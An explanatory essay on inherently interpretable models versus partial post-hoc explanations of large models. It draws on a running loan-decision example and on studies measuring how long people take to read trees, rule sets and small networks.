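# Inherently interpretable models and partial explanations of large models: how much a person can inspect in the time available

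## Models that are their own explanation, and partial explanations of larger ones

An inherently interpretable model is a machine-learning model simple enough for a person to read and follow. The usual example is a short decision tree. Large neural networks, such as those behind chatbots and image recognition, are far too big to read in this way, so people rely on explanations that cover only part of the network. Researchers disagree about whether a small, readable model or a large one with a partial explanation is better when a model helps to decide who gets a loan, a treatment or parole.

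Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as a fixed function that turns an input into a prediction. Each item of data in the input, such as a loan applicant's income or age, is an input feature. The function also contains parameters, which are numbers that stay the same from one applicant to the next. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit past cases, such as old loans whose outcome the bank knows. Newton's law of gravitation is also a model under this definition, with one parameter for the strength of gravity. Gambhir and colleagues take as an axiom that machine-learning models differ from such classical models only in size.

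### One loan decision, two models

Suppose a bank trains a decision tree on its old loans. The tree that comes out has three questions. It starts with whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past two years. A clean record leads on to a question about debt, and a missed payment leads on to a question about employment. The tree has four end points, or leaves, and the whole model fits in four lines:

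- No missed payment, and debt repayments of at most 40 per cent of monthly income: approve.
- No missed payment, and repayments above 40 per cent: refuse.
- A missed payment, and at least three years in the present job: approve.
- A missed payment, and less than three years in the present job: refuse.

The 40 per cent and the three years are parameters, which training picked out of the old loans.

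Now take an applicant who missed a payment last spring, has been in her job for five years, and spends 55 per cent of her income on repayments. The missed payment leads to the employment question, five years is more than three, and the output is "approve". That is the full story of the decision. A reader can also see what would have changed it. With two years in the job she would have got a refusal. With a clean payment record she would have got a refusal as well, because the debt question would then have come into play. So the missed payment helped her, which is absurd, and any loan officer who reads the four lines can spot the fault before the bank lends a penny. The bank needs no second document to explain the tree, because the four lines already cover every applicant who will ever walk in. (They explain the model only. Why people with steady jobs repay their loans is a question about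 the world, and the tree has no answer to it.)

A neural network could do the same job from 30 input features, with two layers of 100 units each. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a parameter, adds up the results and one more parameter, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A final unit turns the second layer's 100 outputs into a score. This network has 13,301 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but scoring one applicant takes 13,100 multiplications. A person who did one every five seconds would need about 18 hours, and would still have very little idea why the applicant got that score.

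The bank might instead give the applicant a list of the three inputs that mattered most: missed payments, debt repayments and years in the job. The tree uses the same three inputs, but the list conveys much less. If each input is a yes-or-no question, there are eight possible combinations of answers. A lending rule has to approve or refuse each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, of which 218 use all three answers. The list does not single out any one of them. It gives no cut-offs and does not show whether a long spell in one job counted for the applicant or against her. It also omits the other 27 inputs, all of which went into every unit of the first layer.

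### Terms for what an explanation covers

A list like this is a post-hoc explanation of a model, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. If the list gives a score for each input, it is an attribution. Another common kind of post-hoc explanation is the surrogate model, a simple model trained to copy the outputs of a complicated one.

Explanations also differ in how many cases they cover. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish local interpretability, which is about the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a loan application, from global interpretability, which is about general patterns. One path through the loan tree is a local explanation, and all four lines together are a global one. Explaining a neural network usually takes a different tool for each. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025),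 in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, give as examples SHAP, which scores how far each input moved one prediction away from the average, and partial dependence plots, which chart how the output varies with an input across a whole dataset.

A partial explanation omits some of what the model computes or some of the cases it handles. The bank's list does both. Being partial is a different fault from being false. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes, while completeness is how much of the computation, and how many of the cases, it covers. "The tree approved her because she has been in her job for five years" is faithful but incomplete, since it omits the missed payment that made her time in the job relevant. If late payers in this bank's town lived mostly in the south, somebody might explain the tree with the rule "northern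 postcodes get loans, southern ones do not". That rule might agree with the tree on nine applicants in ten, and it covers every applicant, but it is false because the tree doesn't use postcodes.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a similar example from American courts. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, and do not use race explicitly. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could copy the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, which would mislead a defendant about what the model does. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, a risk score widely used in the US justice system, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

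The distinction is easy to lose in mathematical notation. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) states the standard set-up clearly, with *f* as the black box, *T* as a candidate simple model and *A* as a region of inputs. *L*(*T*, *f*, *A*) measures how badly *T* approximates *f* on that region, and Ω(*T*) measures how complex *T* is, for instance by its number of rules or its depth. The paper defines a good explanation as one with *L* close to the minimum and a low Ω. The explanation is local if *A* is a small neighbourhood around one applicant, and global if *A* is every possible input. But if *L* only counts disagreements between outputs, the postcode rule scores rather well.

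### Lipton's three levels of transparency

A black box is a model that people cannot follow. Rudin points out that this can be because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because a company keeps it secret. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, and Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could read it if its owner released it. Neural networks are black boxes because they are too complicated. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite a definition under which a model is opaque in this second way if humans cannot follow its computations "within reasonable time".

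The word "reasonable" also appears in the best-known attempt to define a transparent model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished three levels at which a model can be transparent.

*Simulatability* applies to the model as a whole. It requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation up to the prediction by hand in reasonable time, as anyone can with the loan tree. Lipton noted that a tree has two relevant sizes, the size of the whole tree and the length of one pass through it. An evenly branching tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 questions, but each applicant answers only ten. A reader could therefore check each decision in about a minute and still never get through the whole model.

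*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning that a person can put into words. For example, a branch of a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". But the apparent meaning of a parameter can change with the model's other inputs. Lipton observed that the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

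*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For linear models, training provably reaches a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks. A bank that retrains its model every month has more reason to care about this than an applicant it refuses.

A widely used survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats the levels as nested, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not seem to hold in every case, so it is safer to check each level separately. If the bank bought anonymous scores labelled V7 and V12 and trained a three-question tree on them, a clerk could simulate the tree in seconds without knowing what any of it meant. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by these levels, and it limits the depth of its decision trees to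 keep them simulatable.

Lipton's most useful point is that you can't tell much about how interpretable a model is from the family it belongs to. People routinely call linear models interpretable. These models multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, so one with 2,000 inputs needs 2,000 multiplications per prediction. A neural network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has 11 parameters and needs only eight multiplications. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a long or deep one can be less transparent than a compact network. (The linear model may still be more decomposable, since each of its 2,000 weights belongs to one input.) Whether a model is readable then depends on how much time the reader has to understand it. Lipton left open what amount of time is "reasonable", remarking that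 human limits confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since a minute and a week are four orders of magnitude apart.

### Rudin's thesis and the opposing view

Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, people should build inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model therefore departs from it somewhere, and someone who has only one explanation cannot tell whether it does so in that case. Rudin writes that "Explanations must be wrong", which is stronger than the argument supports, because a short explanation can omit things without saying anything false, as the sentence about the applicant's five years in her job did. The concern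 that people cannot tell when an explanation departs from the model still holds. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar position by a different route, with an informal conjecture that only a decision function that is already simple can have useful local explanations for every case.

Rudin considers omission alone a serious flaw in an explanation. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output, can look essentially the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". It shows which pixels mattered but not how they affected the output.

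Rudin's other arguments concern how models are used in practice. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. With an interpretable model, they could see that it was missing. COMPAS also needs more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype one in a hundred, more than half of all forms contain an error. When a black box with an explanation goes wrong, people have to troubleshoot two models. Rudin offers an alternative to COMPAS, a list of three rules found by a computer search of data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin would consider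 a legal rule that bans black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin reports never having met a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but allows that one could exist.

Most of Rudin's examples are tables of data with meaningful columns. The opposing view starts from tasks such as translating a contract, which no four-line decision tree can do. Gambhir and colleagues note that the structure of language is both unknown and highly complex, so a model of it has to be able to represent a very wide range of functions, and this flexibility makes it hard to read. Lipton had already warned that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model able to match people on complex tasks, and that building transparent models to win doctors' trust might mean giving up better health care.

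If a model has to be large, the choice is between a partial explanation and none. In April 2025, Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that understanding a network "is not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance makes it easier to find faults. He heads Anthropic, which sells large language models, so he has a stake in the answer, but he openly acknowledges how incomplete the explanations are. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features (patterns of activity inside the network that stand for something) in a medium-sized model, and he thought even a small model might hold a billion or more. If so, they had found about 3 per cent of the features or less.

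Hatherley and colleagues defend partial explanations as useful to the people who receive them. Doctors' own explanations often do not match how they reached a judgement, yet others rely on them. An approximate account of a model can still help a doctor predict how its output will change with the input and decide when to overrule it. They cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when they had a model with saliency maps than when they had the black box alone. But they grant that human explanations are often biased and encourage overconfidence, so the comparison with doctors also counts against partial explanations. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that approximations are legitimate, as simplifications are elsewhere in science, if researchers acknowledge their limits and test them against evidence.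 Oh excludes generative models, the kind behind chatbots, from the argument.

Some people doubt that an explanation is always necessary. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of sorting mail by postal code, where nobody asks for one because experience has shown that the system works. Doboszewski and Elder make the same case for images of black holes, where astronomers can establish an opaque method's reliability by checking it against independent ones. But an applicant refused by a bank may accept that its network is usually right and still want to know what to contest. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures how much accuracy a black box gains over a readable model, but concedes that no such figure settles the debate, which also depends on whether people can audit a decision, challenge it and obtain a remedy.

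## How much of a model a person can read in a given time

Lipton's test for a readable model depends on what counts as reasonable time, which varies with the reader. Someone choosing a model can make the test concrete by writing down who will read the model, what that person must be able to do afterwards, and how long they have (their time budget). At the bank with the four-line loan tree, a clerk has to confirm that the computer applied the tree correctly to one applicant while others wait. A refused applicant wants to know what would have led to approval, and can spend an evening on it. A regulator who suspects discrimination has to understand how the model treats everybody but may have weeks, so a model that suits the regulator could be useless to the clerk.

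Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed that time constraints help decide what kind of explanation a task needs. Someone making a decision at a patient's bedside or while operating a plant needs to understand the explanation quickly, while a scientist or someone looking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it. They offered this as a hypothesis for others to test, but few did. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, also treated time as a dimension of interpretability, and counted loans among the decisions that leave time for a fuller explanation. But they reported that none of the works they reviewed included real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation. Some used the model's size as a proxy, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, collected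 the open challenges from 58 papers and attributed the challenge of time constraints to only two of them.

### Working through a model by hand

The most direct way to find out whether people can follow a model is to have them calculate its output by hand. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports an online study in which 1,000 people tried this. Its motivating example is a defence attorney who may want to check that a client's risk score follows from the client's data, and then argue about how much the score would change if some detail were different.

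Each participant got three models in random order: a decision tree drawn as a flow chart, a logistic regression (a linear model that converts its total into a number between 0 and 1), and a small neural network. For the regression and the network, the researchers supplied worksheets with blanks, so that participants needed only arithmetic. The inputs were at most five meaningless numbers, called *a*, *b* and so on, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants first worked out whether the model's answer was yes or no. They then answered a "what if" question, giving the model's new answer after one input changed slightly. For this question, they could see their earlier working but had no new blanks to fill in.

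Slack and colleagues analysed answers from the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. The researchers balanced the questions so that someone guessing would get half of each kind right, and both questions right in about a quarter of the pairs.

| Model | Simulation correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
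| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The network's 54 per cent on the "what if" question was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, even though the network was very small. The paper describes one hidden layer of three units, but its worked example has two such layers. On simulation alone, the study found no significant difference between the network and the logistic regression, perhaps because the worksheets were so similar.

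The result for trees should worry the bank more. Nearly a quarter of the people who had no deadline and said they had tried got the wrong answer from a flow chart. If they were guessing, about as many others guessed the right answer.

Slack and colleagues compared different kinds of model by counting the operations a computer performs to produce one output. At each question in a tree, the computer fetches a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and picks a branch. In one of their trees, an input that reaches its leaf after five questions takes 17 operations and one that reaches its leaf after ten takes 32, which fits three operations per question plus two at the end. By the same count, the bank's tree takes eight operations for any applicant. The evenly branching tree with 1,024 leaves takes only 32, because the count covers only one path through the tree.

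Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, on both the simulation and the "what if" question. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. The regressions and networks covered narrower ranges of operation counts, and Slack and colleagues suspect that some people never understood those tasks, which would have hidden a trend. Some simulations of the network took more than 30 minutes. The researchers think that participants kept going because they feared losing their pay, and that someone doing the same task at work might well give up.

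Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues tentatively suggest that people struggle with models of more than 100 operations. This is weak evidence for a general rule because the only models that large in the study were networks. As the paper acknowledges, participants could have failed because of either the amount or the kind of calculation. In a tree, 100 operations would allow a path of about 32 questions, which seems far too many.

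### Seconds per line

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, a group based mainly at Harvard, measured reading time more finely in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), using rule sets. A rule set is a collection of separate if-then rules, and the reader looks for the one that applies. The bank's four lines are one example. The researchers recruited 600 people online, who read rules about what an alien likes to eat or which medicines suit its symptoms, then judged whether a recommended meal or treatment agreed with the rules. The researchers used aliens to stop people from relying on what they knew about food or medicine.

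*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 900 recruits in six experiments. A conference version, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, appeared the same year. Each experiment varied one kind of complexity, in either the recipe or the medical setting. In the experiments on size, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each rule's output had 2 or 5 terms. Other experiments varied how often the relevant inputs recurred, or how many new concepts the reader had to learn. For example, one line might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and a later rule would then use "windy".

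The table gives the average change in response time, in seconds, with the two ends of each range coming from the two settings.

| Change to the rule set | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.3 to +3.8 | +1.0 to +1.2 |
| One more term in the output | +1.3 to +1.7 | +1.6 to +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +4.6 to +8.4 | +5.9 to +6.0 |
| Concepts spelled out inside the rules, without a separate definition | −11.8 to −15.3 | −7.9 to −13.0 |
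| One more repetition of the relevant inputs | +2.1 to +2.4 | +0.9 to +1.9 |

In the later study, each new concept slowed readers several times as much as each new line. Shortening a rule set by inventing a term for every recurring condition may therefore make it slower to use. Researchers in both studies had expected definitions to save time, but found the opposite. Repetition had little effect, although designers of rule-set algorithms have worked to reduce it.

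The two studies' estimates of how much time each line adds differ by a factor of about three. Their tasks differed, since Narayanan and colleagues asked people only whether a recommendation fit the rules. Lage and colleagues also kept the number of times each input appeared the same for rule sets of every length, which may have let people skip most of the extra lines. These differences don't settle which estimate a bank should use.

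In the later study, Lage and colleagues write that the number of lines had a significant effect only in the recipe setting, but their results table shows a significant effect only in the medical setting. The *p*-value there is about 0.00001, while the one for recipes is 0.003, which is too high to be significant after their correction for multiple tests. The text and tables disagree in the same way at several other points, probably because someone swapped the names of the two settings. The estimates are close (1.17 and 1.01 seconds a line), so the size of the effect hardly depends on whether the text or the table is right.

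Size had no significant effect on accuracy in the later study, but people may not read ten lines as reliably as two in all circumstances. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they believe this made the difficulty show up in response times instead. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with time limits, because people preferred to guess when time was running out. Narayanan and colleagues did find that accuracy fell slightly with length, and the fall was significant in the medical setting.

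The reader's task made more difference than the number of lines. Lage and colleagues asked participants to work out a recommendation, check a given one, or say whether changing one input would alter the verdict on it. In the size experiments, participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer the question about a change than to work out a recommendation, and they got it wrong more often. Going from two lines to ten added only about nine seconds. In the study by Slack and colleagues, participants spent less time on the "what if" question than on working out the model's output, but they had just done the latter and had their working in front of them. The bank's clerk and the refused applicant could therefore need different amounts of time with the same four lines.

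Lage and colleagues excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left only 367 of the 900 recruits. The average seconds per line therefore describe people who could already handle such rules.

### A rule set for a two-minute reader

Suppose a loan officer has two minutes to work out what a rule set recommends for one applicant. The estimate below is calculated from published averages, and nobody has tested it.

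The calculation needs a starting time, which is awkward, because Lage and colleagues reported response times relative to each person's own average. Their conference version does give the average length of a session, 19.42 minutes. Most sessions had 18 questions, so a question took about 65 seconds. This is probably too high, since the session also included a tutorial, practice questions and ratings of difficulty. It could be too low if the average includes people whom the researchers later excluded, some of whom were rushing through for the money. The rule sets in the size experiments had 2, 5 or 10 lines, or 5.7 on average. If each further line costs *s* seconds, the number of lines that fits into 120 seconds is

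*n* = 5.7 + (120 − 65) / *s*.

*n* is 56 at the later study's figure of about 1.1 seconds a line, and 21 at the earlier study's figure of about 3.5 seconds. Both values are well above ten lines, the top of the tested range, and there is no reason to expect the time per line to stay constant up to 56. A reader might lose their place, or give up searching and guess.

The evidence supports a rule set of at most ten lines. By the same arithmetic, a rule set of that length takes 70 to 80 seconds, which leaves some time for complications. Three new concepts would add 18 seconds by the later study's figures and up to 25 by the earlier study's. A question about a change to the input would take roughly ten seconds longer than the average question. With the slowest figure at every step, the total is 117 seconds, so the officer would only just finish.

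Two minutes is also an average here, and many readers take longer. If the bank enforces the limit, the slower ones will guess, as the participants in the pilots did. But every question in these experiments came with a new rule set, whereas a loan officer applies the same one every day and should get faster. Ten short rules without invented vocabulary seem a reasonable first draft for a two-minute check, and the bank should then test them on its own staff.

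Shortening a rule set also appears to have limited benefits. Cutting it from ten lines to two would save nine seconds by the later figures and 28 by the earlier ones, out of more than a minute. People seem to spend much of the time reading the case and the question and looking up terms. A better layout might save the clerk as much time as a smaller model. Both groups of researchers found in pilots that text placement and the colouring of terms affected speed and accuracy.

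Participants answered questions about one case at a time. They were not asked to describe what a rule set does overall or to find a fault in it, so these results don't cover a regulator, who has to understand the model as a whole.

### Working memory and the appeal of longer models

People who want a fixed limit on the size of a model often turn to psychology. Narayanan and Lage cite George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory at once. Nelson Cowan later put the figure closer to four. These estimates don't by themselves show that a readable model should have at most seven rules, or at most four.

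A reader with the rules on paper doesn't need to remember them all, only the case and the rule they are checking. Lage and colleagues found no significant drop in accuracy between two lines of rules and ten. Memory limits should matter more for someone who has to carry the model in their head, such as a doctor on a ward round. They should also matter when one rule has many conditions, or when the reader has to add up a long column of numbers without writing anything down.

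An item in Miller's sense can also be a large unit that the reader already knows, which psychologists call a chunk. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that which chunks a reader has depends on experience. A clinician may already group autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, so a rule that uses the group is quick to read. The participants who saw "windy" for the first time had to learn the concept. This may be why new concepts slowed readers so much in the experiments, though the experiments did not compare familiar concepts with unfamiliar ones. The loan officer can probably read "overstretched" faster if the bank has used the term for years than if a data scientist coined it last week.

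Lage and colleagues cite two studies in which more information sometimes helped people understand a model. Allahyari and Lavesson asked people how understandable they found various models, and found that larger ones were sometimes easier to interpret. Kulesza and colleagues studied a recommendation system and found that complete explanations were important for forming an accurate picture of how it worked. In experiments with apartment prices, however, longer models were harder for people to simulate.

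Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A person can find a longer model more convincing because it mentions everything they would have considered, yet take longer to apply it. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected domain experts to prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know. That preference is a good reason to give the regulator or a senior underwriter more than ten lines, but the bank can learn little from it about whether the clerk can use that many lines in two minutes.

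### How long people spend when nobody makes them

Many readers use less time than they have. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the vast majority of participants did not read every explanation in detail. The researchers expected hasty participants to do worse, but accuracy on the first decision was 65.4 per cent when people took under two seconds and 64.6 per cent when they took more than 20. Many of the tasks were apparently easy enough to solve at a glance, so reading may still help on harder ones.

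Other recent studies also find a weak link, if any, between time and understanding. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people used explanations to identify what a game-playing program was trying to achieve. The correlation between their total time and their accuracy was 0.325, so time accounted for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people spent between 4.9 and 35.8 minutes on the study, and their time was unrelated to how well they thought they had understood, although such self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test of understanding.

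These correlations are consistent with the finding that longer rule sets take longer to use. The correlations compare different people doing the same task, and a person may be slow because they are careful or because they are confused. The rule-set experiments compared each person's results across models of different sizes, which is the comparison needed to choose a size.

An explanation does not necessarily add to the total time a person needs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports that people given an explanation of a program's behaviour took an average of 3.55 minutes per scenario, while those without one took 3.68 minutes, a difference that was not significant. The explanation may have reduced the time people needed to work out the behaviour by about as much as it took to read.

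Evidence on professionals is scarce. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians thought aloud while looking at explanations of a model that predicts whether a patient needs hospital care. They spent an average of 17 seconds on the SHAP scores and just over 30 seconds on the kind of explanation they looked at longest. Two people are too few to generalize from, but if 30 seconds is typical, a designer who assumes two minutes of attention is assuming too much. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* tested several formats on 22 clinicians who were diagnosing lung disease with a conversational AI system. The format was associated with how long they took and how much mental effort they reported. Decision trees were the least tiring and flow charts the most. The study detected no effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses, but with 22 people it could easily have missed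 one.

A designer can also skip the general figures and time the intended readers. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, built this into the choice of a model. They first trained many models that were accurate enough, then measured how long people took to simulate some of them, and gave each model a score for each case:

score = maximum time − average time taken, or zero if the average exceeds the maximum.

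The experiments used the maximum time only to exclude outliers, but a bank could set it to the two minutes its clerk has. A program used the scores so far to choose which model to try next, because each score requires a study with people.

They also compared four common measures of a tree's size: the number of nodes, the number of inputs used in the tree, the average length of a path, and the average number of different inputs on a path. The best model by one measure could rank far down by another. In their simulations, applying the right measure to a small sample of cases picked better models than applying the wrong measure precisely. When they timed people, the results tended to favour different measures on different datasets. They cite a case in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones, which no penalty on size would have predicted.

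## When a model is too large to inspect in full

The bank's clerk, the refused applicant and the regulator need to read different amounts of the same model. The clerk only has to follow one case from input to output. The applicant also has to look at parts of the model that her case never reached, to find out what would have changed her result. The regulator has to check the whole model. These jobs take about the same time in the four-line loan tree, because it has only three questions. With a larger model, the clerk may finish in a minute while the regulator needs months.

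### Counting the steps in each job

In the evenly branching tree with 1,024 leaves, the clerk makes ten comparisons. If no path uses the same input twice, the applicant can test whether one different answer would have got her the loan by switching each of her ten answers in turn and following her real answers from there to a leaf. Switching the first answer leaves nine questions, switching the second leaves eight, and so on, which adds 9 + 8 + … + 0 = 45 comparisons. Trying every pair of changes adds another 120. The regulator has to read all 1,023 questions.

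Now suppose the bank trains 500 trees of this size and follows their majority vote. Researchers call a model that combines many smaller ones an ensemble, and an ensemble of trees a forest. Each case now takes 5,000 comparisons, and the forest has 512,000 leaves. The table gives the number of comparisons for each job and the time they take at a guessed five seconds each, excluding the time for counting votes.

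| Model | Follow one case | Test every single change | Read every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan tree, 4 leaves | 2 (10 seconds) | 3 (15 seconds) | 3 (15 seconds) |
| One tree, 1,024 leaves | 10 (50 seconds) | 55 (5 minutes) | 1,023 (85 minutes) |
| 500 trees, 512,000 leaves | 5,000 (7 hours) | 27,500 (38 hours) | 511,500 (710 hours) |

A model can be too large to read in full and still explain each case completely, as the large tree does. The forest also has a complete record of each case, but its 500 paths and vote take seven hours to read, and few people have that much time.

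### Conditions that the prediction does not need

A path through a decision tree accurately records what the computer checked. People also tend to read it as a list of reasons, which can mislead them because some of the conditions may have made no difference.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, give an example that translates easily into lending. Suppose a bank approves anyone who owns a home and has savings, and also anyone who has a steady job and a clean payment record. Standard training programs turn this rule into a tree with seven leaves:

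- Home, savings: approve.
- Home, no savings, steady job, clean record: approve.
- Home, no savings, steady job, missed payment: refuse.
- Home, no savings, no steady job: refuse.
- No home, steady job, clean record: approve.
- No home, steady job, missed payment: refuse.
- No home, no steady job: refuse.

A homeowner with no savings, a steady job and a clean record gets a loan under the second line. His job and record are enough, because every line that ends in a refusal includes either a missed payment or the lack of a steady job. His house and his lack of savings make no difference, but if the bank sends him the second line as its explanation, it tells him that he was approved partly because he has no savings.

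His job and his record together form a sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. In symbols, let *f* be the model, *x* the applicant's inputs and *S* a set of inputs. *S* is a sufficient reason if

*f*(*x* on *S*, *z* elsewhere) = *f*(*x*) for every possible *z*.

A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any value from it would break the guarantee. This one is minimal because without the steady job, the homeowner could fall under the fourth line, and without the clean record, he could fall under the third. A program can find a minimal sufficient reason by starting with all the conditions on the path and dropping them one at a time. It puts a condition back if the remaining ones could lead to a leaf with the opposite output.

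One case can have several minimal reasons. Suppose an applicant in the original four-line loan tree has a clean record, repayments of 30 per cent of her income and five years in her job. Her path includes the clean record and the low repayments, and neither is redundant. But the low repayments and the five years in her job would also have been enough, because she would pass whichever question her payment record led to. If she expects to miss a payment next month, this second reason is more useful, although her path doesn't include her job.

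Unnecessary conditions are common. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) trained trees on public datasets with two programs. The first is designed to produce readable trees, and even with its depth limited to six, an average of 32.1 per cent of the paths in its trees contained a redundant condition. The figure was 46.9 per cent for the second program, whose trees were deeper on average. In a very deep tree for thyroid data, a path of 40 conditions shrank to a reason with five or six inputs, partly because such paths test the same input repeatedly. Removing the redundancy took a fraction of a second per tree on average.

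Better training can't always prevent the problem. Izza and colleagues prove this with a rule that approves an applicant who meets at least one of *m* conditions. A decision tree has to check the conditions in some order, so an applicant who meets only the last one gets a path with *m* conditions, even though that one is enough for approval. This happens in every tree that represents the rule correctly, including the smallest.

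They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. That conclusion depends on the definition. A clerk who has to confirm that the computer applied the tree correctly needs the whole path, including redundant conditions. The minimal reason suits the applicant better, but it's harder to check. She would have to go through every leaf with the opposite output, which could be about 512 leaves in the large tree, or else trust the program that produced the reason. The reason must also guarantee the output for combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. It may therefore include a condition that isn't needed for any real applicant, unless the program is set to ignore those combinations.

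### Questions that a computer can answer quickly

If a model is too large for a person to search, a computer may be able to search it instead. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard such a search is for different kinds of model. They used models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and four questions that a person might ask about a case.

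In the table, "fast" means that some method answers the question in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that nobody knows of such a method, and computer scientists generally believe none exists. The column for trees also covers decision diagrams, whose branches can rejoin after splitting, as long as no path tests an input twice.

| Question | Trees and decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
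|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to flip the output? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| Given some of the inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

For a tree, a program can find the smallest change by working upwards from the leaves. At each question it stores the fewest changes that would lead from there to the opposite output, so the number stored at the first question is the answer. The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find. Dropping conditions one at a time yields a minimal reason, meaning one from which nothing more can be dropped, but a different reason may be smaller. In a tree trained on census data, Izza and colleagues found a path with one minimal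 reason of five inputs and another of six. Finding the smallest can mean searching an enormous number of sets of inputs.

In a linear model each input contributes separately to the total, so a program can rank the contributions and add inputs, starting with the largest, until the rest can no longer reverse the output. Counting is hard because a great many combinations of weights might reach the threshold. Barceló and colleagues show that counting becomes manageable when the weights are small whole numbers, and that a program can approximate the count efficiently even when they aren't.

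Networks are the worst overall, though they tie with linear models on counting. To find the smallest sufficient reason, a program has to search through many sets of features, and even checking one set is hard. Requiring a reason to hold only with a certain probability doesn't remove the difficulty. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports hardness results for such reasons in both networks and forests.

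Forests lose most of the advantages of single trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding the smallest change that alters a prediction is fast for one tree but hard for a forest. Testing single changes in 500 trees is tedious but feasible, but if none works, the number of combinations to try grows very quickly. Using fewer trees solves this, while making them smaller does not in general, because the running time of the paper's methods grows roughly as *m*^*k* for *k* trees with *m* leaves each. Three trees with 1,024 leaves give about a billion combinations, while 500 give a number with more than 1,500 digits. Combining linear models is worse, because the problem is already hard with two.

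### Explaining every case at once

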